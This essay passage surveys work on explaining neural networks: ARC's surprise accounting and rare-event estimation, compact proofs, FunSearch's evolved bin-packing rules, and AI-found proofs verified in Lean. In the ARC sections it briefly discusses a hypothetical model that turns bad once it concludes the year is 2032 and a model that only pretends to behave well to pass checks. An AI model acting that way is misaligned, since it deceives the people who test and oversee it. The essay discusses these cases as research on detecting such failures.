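where c₀ and c₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, knowing which of the two is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two they ought to be equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when x and y are so close that this small mismatch outweighs the difference between them.

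The error rate follows from geometry. The inputs come from a bell curve centred on zero, so the point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction. The line where the network changes its answer differs from the correct line, x = y, by an angle of about 2⁻¹² radians. This leaves two thin slivers of wrong answers, and their share of the full circle is

2 × 2⁻¹² / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. It also describes the failure region, which consists of pairs of almost equal numbers.

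### Two scores

One way to score this explanation is *surprise accounting*, which measures surprise in bits. A fact with a one in two chance of being true carries one bit, and a fact with a one in 2¹¹ chance carries 11. The total is the surprise of every fact the explanation relies on, plus any surprise about the accuracy that remains once those facts are known.

| Step in the explanation | Bits |
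|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which of c₀ and c₁ is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of c₀ and c₁, in two regions | 22 |
| Surprise left over | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC regards a network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. On this view, a full explanation should need only the unlikely facts that training had to find to make the network work. ARC thinks 40 bits of optimisation is plausible for this network, because training probably had to make c₀ and c₁ almost equal. But nobody measured the optimisation directly. The storage size of the weights gives only an upper limit, which would be 320 bits for ten 32-bit weights, so whether the network counts as fully understood is partly a matter of judgement.

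The other score is the squared error of the estimate for a given amount of computation. The benchmark is random sampling, where averaging N runs gives an expected squared error of V/N if the outputs have variance V. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many runs. A good explanation should do at least as well with the same amount of computation.

Both scores can show when an explanation only lists cases. Checking every region works for the ten-parameter network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates do about as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but it used the analysis to build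 an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

### A network that resists explanation

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers one at a time, updates 16 hidden units after each, and finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the units hold. One holds the largest number read before the latest one, or zero if none of those was positive. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, and for two of them that maximum leaves out one recent number.

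Finding the maximum after leaving out one number is useful for this task. In the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 5, the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

ARC doesn't accept this explanation, although it looks like a good one. The hand-built network needs 22 hidden units and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't be an exact copy of it. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that ARC could not interpret. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors combine. As a result, nobody can use these findings to calculate that the accuracy is 95.3% rather than 90% or 99%.

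A reader who tried the problem soon found a simple formula for some of the units. It used the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived, and it accounted for about 99% of the variation in those units' activity. Despite this close fit, the reader considered the explanation far from complete and had not yet looked at the other ten units.

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does, and would consider success a major breakthrough. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC proposes testing a method on many copies of the network with random noise added to their weights.

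### Why sampling fails on rare events

ARC is mainly interested in events too rare to estimate from a million runs of a network. Matching sampling is therefore a less modest aim than it may seem, even though anyone can run a small network that many times. An event with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million runs, and estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs.

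Structure can make this much easier. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million. ARC points out that if they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities, but it would take about 10¹⁸ to see the catastrophe itself. An estimate of the catastrophe's probability that assumes the three conditions are independent is only as reliable as the account of the structure behind it. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

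ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a good enough account always exists. It holds that, for any type of network, there is a mechanistic method of estimating the average output with

computing time ≤ C · N · T

average squared error ≤ V/N

where T is the time for one run, N is the number of samples it competes with, and C is a constant. The method also receives an explanation of the particular network, which can't be much longer than the network's own list of weights. To stop the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the method to do well on average over many random questions about the network.

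The argument for the conjecture is that there must be a reason for a circuit's average output. If a rough analysis suggests that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time, the gap is too large to be chance when there are so many possible inputs. Perhaps only the first ten bits of the input matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that the other bits don't matter, the method can check those 1,024 cases directly. This intuition is reasonable, but it isn't a proof, and an explanation may exist that no one can find. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which another program builds the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

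The principle has largely replaced surprise accounting in ARC's work. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) said that it had been hard to explain why an explanation needed to meet the earlier requirements about surprise, whereas a better estimate is clearly useful.

### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC had first tried to estimate rare events in trained language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models with one, two and four layers. They gave each model random strings of a certain kind, such as English words or fragments of computer code, and tested methods for estimating how often a particular word or symbol would be its top prediction. They chose words and symbols with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion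 times on each kind of string, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common. Each hit then counts as

p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the altered one. If an input is a thousand times as likely under the altered distribution, a hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit.

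Another method recorded the model's activity just before the output in n runs and split each record into two parts that were uncorrelated across runs. Combining every first part with every second part gave n² artificial records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate was the share of these records that would produce the rare output. The method treated the two parts as independent, although being uncorrelated does not guarantee this.

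In trained models, importance sampling, a well-designed search for inputs that trigger the event, did best. The method based on internal activity, which ARC had hoped would win, came second, and both beat ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton still expect such searches to fail in the cases that matter most. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might be unable to write a convincing document from 2032, so they would never trigger the bad behaviour, but the branch that checks the date would still exist inside the model. The experiments are much simpler than this, covering only single-word outputs and inputs whose parts are independent.

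Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem with the scoring. Wu and Hilton had measured an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

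Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They also tried a new method that works on a model's internal activity and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six steps with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method did better than Wu and Hilton's internal method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, the older method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer overestimates.

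### Wide networks with random weights

After the language-model experiments, ARC went back to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) reports a method that is more efficient than sampling on networks with random weights. In these networks, each unit receives signals from every unit in the previous layer. (Gabriel Wu led the earlier study, and Wilson Wu is an author of this one.)

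A single unit shows the idea. Suppose the sum z going into the unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit outputs max(0, z). Its average output is exactly

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Estimating this number to within about 1% by sampling would take about 21,000 samples. The unit's output no longer follows a bell curve, but each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many roughly independent quantities is close to a bell curve. The method repeats the calculation layer by layer, tracking means, how units vary together, and further quantities called *cumulants* that describe the remaining departure from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation and, in wide enough networks, gives a more accurate answer.

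Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of their method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the target accuracy is high enough. The proof covers units with polynomial responses. In experiments with the usual max(0, z) units and 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

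The method did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. An estimate from that many samples would usually be zero.

These gains depend on the weights being random. Training adds structure that the method does not account for, and finding that structure is the hard part of explaining a trained network. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the weights stop being random during training.

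Depth is a problem even when the weights are random. In 2026, ARC ran a public competition on networks with 32 layers of 256 units. jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* reports that careful sampling remained the best approach in the first phase. One team combined sampling with a formula. It used the formula to measure its sampling error after the first nine layers, then corrected its final estimate accordingly.

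### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

*Compact proofs* turn an explanation of a network into a guaranteed lower limit on its accuracy, whereas an estimate can be wrong without any warning. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

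The simplest proof runs a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A shorter proof needs some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that it gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They also proved that, for this type of network, checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. Still shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, for example by replacing the network's attention weights with a simple pattern that depends only on the size of each number.

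| Proof | Calculations, roughly | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism, with the best approximations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one of the mathematical refinements | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first use of the mechanism makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. All these guarantees are true, since the networks get more than 99% right, but the shorter proofs establish less of that accuracy. The gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy measures what the explanation leaves out. With proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues could guarantee higher accuracy for networks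 whose attention weights were closer to the simple pattern.

Much of the loss arises because a proof has to allow for the worst case of anything unexplained. Suppose an explanation leaves out a hundred small effects, each shifting a score up or down by 0.01. If the effects are independent, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances can grow until the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating typical behaviour instead might avoid this, and ARC has taken that approach. Solvers like those that check aircraft networks also give guarantees, but they don't use an explanation.

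### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC expects an explanation of a large network to be about as long as the network's list of weights, and possibly as incomprehensible. A program, rather than a person, would read it. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for it.

Calling the object an explanation is defensible by Woodward's standard, because it would help answer many what-if questions. But it would not be a short description that a person can grasp. That matters less to developers looking for failures if the program gives reliable failure rates, because they could train a network to lower its estimated rate of catastrophe without knowing what the catastrophes would look like. Users are worse off. The shop in the dumbbell example needed to know which pictures the network would get wrong, and an unreadable explanation might give it only a failure rate. Hilton thinks the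 method could at least narrow down the dangerous inputs, for instance to those that activate three particular units at once.

### Doubts about trained networks

A more basic doubt is whether anyone can find such explanations for networks trained on real data. A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 argued that these explanations must accept some facts without a reason. For example, a language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains that further. But if an explanation can accept any fact this way, it could also accept that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, and a model that only pretends to behave well would pass.

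The critic also worried that a program looking for explanations might run out of time on harmless matters before reaching anything dangerous. For example, it might work on connecting falling apples with the Moon's orbit when the model itself had never connected them. The critic recalled that people at ARC usually gave the full plan a 10 to 20% chance of success, and thought even that was too high.

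In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher clarified that everything happening inside a computation should have an explanation, and that only facts about the outside data may go without one. For example, a researcher should be able to work out from a chess program's weights how much less likely the program is to beat a given opponent after losing its queen. The facts accepted without explanation should also be as simple as possible. A method that prefers simple facts could accept "Obama follows Barack", which takes up very few of a model's parameters, but would not accept "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. It wants one explanation of the whole network that helps answer any typical question about it.

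Another researcher at ARC, in an account of the agenda, gives a reason for treating data differently. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so someone has to measure it. This is fairly safe because the outside world, unlike a model's weights, was not shaped by training that rewards looking good to testers. The researcher also argues for building explanations during training, because a finished network's workings could in theory be hidden too well for any practical analysis to reveal.

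These replies make the plan more precise, but they are not evidence that it works. According to the same account, ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

Critics also question whether explaining a network's loss would reveal rare dangerous behaviour. A fault that occurs once in a billion inputs changes the accuracy by a billionth, so an estimate that is off by a hundredth of a percentage point could miss it. ARC proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe directly, using a separate program to decide what counts as one. That program would have to be reliable, and the error in the estimate could still be larger than a small probability. ARC has also hoped to detect when a network gets a good result by an unusual route, but how this would work was still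 unclear in the 2026 account.

### Judging explanations by several virtues

Others doubt that a single number can measure an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two teams explained how the same network performed a task. Both explanations seemed valid, but they contradicted each other. To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw up a list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science. They give most weight to three of them:

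- *Simplicity*, which they measure in several ways, including the length of the explanation.
- *Fruitfulness*, which is success on data that was not available when someone made the explanation.
- Being *hard to vary*, which means that no small change would improve the balance between fit and complexity.

They also value explanations that cover many behaviours with the same parts, or that rest on general laws about neural networks. They rated four methods of explanation by these virtues and found compact proofs promising, because this method favours explanations that are both accurate and simple. Most research on circuits inside networks scored poorly on using general laws, and compact proofs scored only moderately well.

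This standard is closer to ARC's than it first appears. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity

With the sign reversed, this is the complexity of the explanation plus the remaining surprise, which is very similar to ARC's total surprise. Both scores penalise adding a correction to a bad explanation for every case it gets wrong.

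The longer list adds fruitfulness and breadth. An account of the ten-parameter network can predict its error rate almost perfectly without helping to explain any other network, and ARC's scores would not reflect this limitation. But the list doesn't specify how to weigh one virtue against another, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated the four methods by judgement. They also regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question. Researchers can compare two explanations more definitely by turning each into a compact proof and seeing which guarantees more accuracy for the same length. However, nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger networks.

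## Programs and proofs found by machine search

ARC's networks are lists of numbers, which is one reason even tiny ones are hard to explain. Other searches return text that a person can read line by line. Since 2023, language models have written short programs that beat standard methods on some tasks, and in 2026 they found proofs and counterexamples for famous problems in mathematics. A person can read a program without knowing why it works or where it will fail. A correct proof rules out failure in every case the theorem covers, but people may still not know why the theorem is true.

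### A rule for packing bins

In bin packing, the goal is to fit items of various sizes into as few bins of a fixed capacity as possible. In the online version, each item must go into a bin as soon as it arrives, before the later items are known. Two simple, standard rules are *first fit*, which uses the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which uses the fullest bin with enough room.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a system called FunSearch to look for better rules. A person writes a scoring procedure and the fixed parts of a program, and a language model writes the key function, which here gives each bin a priority for the next item. FunSearch shows the model two earlier functions, favouring short and high-scoring ones, and prompts it for a better version. It runs the new function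 on sample problems and stores it with its score. The search drew about a million samples from the model.

One of the resulting rules is for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. It depends only on the gap an item would leave in each bin.

| Gap left in the bin | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.9 to 0.98 |
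| more than 21 | 0.99 |

The item goes into the bin with the highest priority, or the first such bin if there is a tie. An empty bin always has a priority of 0.99, so the rule never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. It fills a bin almost completely if it can, and otherwise leaves plenty of room.

Suppose items of size 70, 65, 78 and 82 arrive in that order.

| Item | Best fit | FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|
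| 70 | bin 1, leaving 80 | bin 1, leaving 80 |
| 65 | bin 1, leaving 15 | bin 2, leaving 85 |
| 78 | bin 2, leaving 72 | bin 1, leaving 2 |
| 82 | bin 3, leaving 68 | bin 2, leaving 3 |

Best fit needs three bins, while FunSearch's rule needs two. On the smallest set of test problems, FunSearch's rule used 5.3% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and best fit used 5.8% more. On the set with the most items, FunSearch's rule used 2.5% more and best fit used 4.9% more. Another FunSearch rule is for item sizes that follow a Weibull distribution (a single-humped curve common in scheduling problems). With 100,000 items, that rule used 0.03% more bins than the minimum, and best fit used 3.79% more.

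### Readable code that still needed explaining

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe FunSearch's programs as fairly easy to interpret, and noticed that several avoid leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined this further in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, and think the rule in the table works for two reasons. The smallest item is 20, so no later item can fill a gap below 20. Many items are also still to come, so a bin with plenty of room will probably get a good match later.

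This explanation also suggests where the rule will fail. If the deliveries in the example had stopped after the second item, FunSearch's rule would have used two bins and best fit only one. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit does better on average when there are fewer than 90 items. A reader can work out without running the program that small items should cause trouble too. If every item has size 10, the rule stops filling a bin after 12 items, because a thirteenth would leave a gap of 20. Best fit puts 15 in each bin, so the rule needs 25% more bins.

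The Weibull rule has only a few lines of code but is much harder to understand. If s is the size of the item, b the free space in a bin and c the free space in the emptiest bin, the rule first calculates

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

for each bin. It then reverses the sign unless the item fits exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, although a bin's neighbour in the list has no bearing on how well the item fits.

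Herrmann and Pallez could not explain this last step from the code, so they compared the program's choices, item by item, with those of a simple rule that always picks the emptiest bin already in use. They concluded that the program uses an exact fit if there is one. Otherwise, it usually picks the emptiest bin in use if this leaves a gap of more than about 20, and opens a new bin if not. The threshold of 20 appears nowhere in the code. They point out that they would have needed the same experiments if the code had been hidden.

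Herrmann and Pallez used the pattern they found to write a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The rule puts an item in the tightest-fitting bin if that leaves a gap of at most a. Otherwise it uses a bin that would keep a gap of at least b, or a new bin if there is none. Tuning the two numbers for each kind of problem took minutes on a laptop, and the tuned rule did slightly better than FunSearch's rules on the problems those rules had evolved for. Herrmann and Pallez concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they already knew that something better than best fit existed.

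Reading the code was more useful on another of FunSearch's tasks, finding large sets of points with no three in a line. The researchers noticed that one program treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that the set it produced had a matching symmetry, then searched only for symmetric sets. The original program had raised a lower bound on the growth rate of such sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202. How much readable code helps people understand a result therefore depends a good deal on the program.

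### Mapping where a rule wins and loses

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, against five standard ones on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Best fit did best overall. The Weibull rule was the worst on all 12 collections, and its average excess was almost 20 times that of best fit. But on 10,000-item problems like those it had evolved on, its excess was 0.37%, compared with 4% for best fit.

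FunSearch's rule for items from 20 to 100 came second overall, but this may not mean its idea generalises. Its thresholds of 7 and 21 are fixed, and many of the collections have bins with capacities of 1,000 or more. Gaps that small are rare in such large bins, so the rule will usually pick the first bin with enough room, just as first fit does.

Average scores don't show which problems suit which rule. *Instance space analysis*, a method developed by the mathematician Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues, draws a map of them:

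1. Describe each problem by a list of measurements, called features.
2. Keep the features that are most useful for telling apart the problems that suit different algorithms.
3. Place the problems on a flat map so that the features and the algorithms' performance change as steadily as possible across it.
4. Mark the areas where each algorithm does well.

To get clear examples, Sim and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find orders of items for which one rule needed fewer bins than all the others. They found 900 such orders, 100 for each rule except one of the standard ones. They treated each list of item sizes as a series of measurements over time, calculated 209 statistics from it and kept ten of them.

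On the resulting map, the evolved rules and the standard ones perform best in largely separate areas, with some overlap in the middle. Each rule evolved on Weibull problems has a small area of its own. FunSearch's rule for items of size 20 to 100 shares an area with best fit.

The map shows roughly where each rule fails, without explaining the rule, but only for the kinds of problem it includes. All 900 problems had item sizes between 20 and 100. Another FunSearch rule generalised best on these problems, coming within 1% of the winner on 28% of those it had not won. The same rule ranked eighth on the 12 independent collections, which have much more varied item sizes.

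Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, are more optimistic about evolved code for running computer systems. One of their programs spreads a large AI model's work across processors and rebalances it five times as fast as the best method they knew of. Another, which schedules jobs on rented cloud machines, saved roughly 30% more than an expert's version. Each search took a few hours and cost at most a few tens of dollars, and the researchers say they readily understood all the solutions.

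They argue that such code is easy to verify because engineers can run it on representative workloads and measure the results. But this is validation, and the Weibull rule passed the same kind of test. A search that scores programs only on a fixed set of workloads does not penalize those that *overfit*, meaning that they do well by relying on peculiarities of those workloads. Engineers who understand the code may notice this, but they would also need to know which peculiarities will be missing in use.

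### A counterexample anyone can check

In mathematics, a single example can settle a question. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. If the determinant is not zero there, different nearby inputs have different outputs, so the map can be reversed locally. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed.

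On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three inputs, found with the company's model Claude Fable. Writing p for 1 + xy, the three outputs are

p³z + y²p(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xp²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output does not determine the input. Checking this takes minutes. For the second input, xy = −3/2 and p = −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the example with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

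The conjecture is therefore false for three or more inputs, though it is still open for two. The calculation doesn't show why such a map exists. For a typical map of this size, the determinant would contain more than a thousand terms that vary with x, y and z. Here they all cancel, and the reason isn't apparent from the formulas.

### Tao's digestion

The mathematician Terence Tao set out a reason the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Others had already explained the example geometrically, and Tao wanted a version with as few unexplained coincidences as possible. It starts by multiplying two simple polynomials in the variables s and t:

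L = as + bt

Q = cs² + dst + et²

The product is a cubic. If it has three different factors, L₁L₂L₃, it can come from three pairs: L₁ times L₂L₃, L₂ times L₁L₃, or L₃ times L₁L₂. Multiplication therefore turns three different inputs into the same output, as a counterexample must.

Two conditions on the coefficients supply most of what is still missing:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

The left side of the first equation is zero exactly when L is a factor of Q, so setting it to 1 ensures that L is not a factor of Q. A small change to L and Q can't make them swap factors, so nearby inputs always have different products, and the map can be reversed locally. The condition also rules out doubling L and halving Q, which would give the same product. The second equation fixes one coefficient of the cubic at 1, which leaves the other three as outputs.

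The inputs are now five numbers that satisfy two equations, but the conjecture is about three numbers that can take any value. Tao therefore had to show that the two descriptions are equivalent. If a is not zero, the equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is zero, they become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c are both 1, and d and e can take any value. In both cases, two numbers remain free once a is fixed. Tao then found three coordinates that cover both cases. In those coordinates, multiplying L by Q is Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes.

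This explains why the three inputs share an output. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

and each input corresponds to a different choice of factor for L. The same reasoning covers every other output. If the cubic has three different factors, it comes from three inputs. If two factors are the same up to a constant, it comes from one input, because L has to be the factor that differs. If all three are the same, no input produces it. The original check covers a single output, whereas the explanation shows which outputs are ambiguous and makes it easy to construct more of them.

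One step remains a coincidence. Essentially three kinds of condition could take the place of ad + bc = 1, and only this kind makes the inputs equivalent to three free numbers. Tao verified this by calculation but did not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation". *Jacobian Conjecture* by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen gives a less complete account. It uses simple properties to explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but does not explain the numbers in front of them.

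### What a Lean check covers

Most proofs found by AI are too long to check by hand, so mathematicians often rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

A successful check shows that the code proves the theorem stated in the code, which may not be the theorem in the accompanying paper. The Xena Project, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to test Lean code written by AI before trusting it (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). According to the post, nobody had done this systematically for the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. A passage from the post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, and that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's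 main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass. The developers have since fixed it, and mathematicians can guard against such bugs by running a proof through several independent checkers.

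Even if the theorem is the right one and the code is sound, the paper may explain a different proof from the one in the code. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the code did not match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, the paper may not explain why the checked proof works.

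### A proof that nobody yet understands

In November 2026, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians confirmed that the code states the original hypothesis and assumes only the usual axioms, and that several independent checkers accepted it. Many of OpenAI's theorems had not undergone these tests.

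Alpöge does not yet follow all the arguments in the proof, and the mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. One team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, as Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. That is less than half a percent of the original, but like the Weibull rule, a short formal proof can still be hard to follow.

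### Whether verification is enough

Mathematicians disagree about what such a result is worth, as physicists do about unexplained detector designs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority, and does not claim to know that a result is true before studying it and being personally convinced. This standard is demanding, since mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never checked, but they can usually ask someone who understands the proofs of those theorems.

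Another complaint is that finding out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true was never the main reason to want a proof, since most mathematicians already assumed it was. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Tao, speaking months before the proof, as saying that people value such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The article adds that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains ideas that would help elsewhere.

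But the verdict is useful even without those ideas. Hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those consequences now hold whether or not anyone understands the proof. People can use a theorem if they understand its statement, even if they don't understand its proof. This is a good reply to *The Legibility Problem*, an Asimov Press essay about AI in science, which argues that people can't use discoveries they can't interpret. The essay's claim is more plausible for discoveries expressed in concepts that people don't have, and the essay recommends building AI systems specifically to explain such discoveries.

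Mathematical institutions ask for more than a computer check. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, lists unreliable results among the risks of AI in mathematics, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Formal checking helps with that risk but does not make a proof easier to understand. The Association for Human Mathematics disputes that results like these count as advances in mathematics. Other researchers dismissed its protest as an attempt to protect the profession.

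At a Royal Society meeting in October 2026, many leading mathematicians complained that AI companies were publishing nearly impenetrable papers and keeping details secret. OpenAI had just announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists studied it.

The committee later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the problem excludes. No proof checker could have raised this objection, because it concerns what the theorem says. Woit also notes that within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. If AI can explain proofs this quickly, long proofs may be obscure only briefly,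 but someone will have to check that each explanation matches the code.
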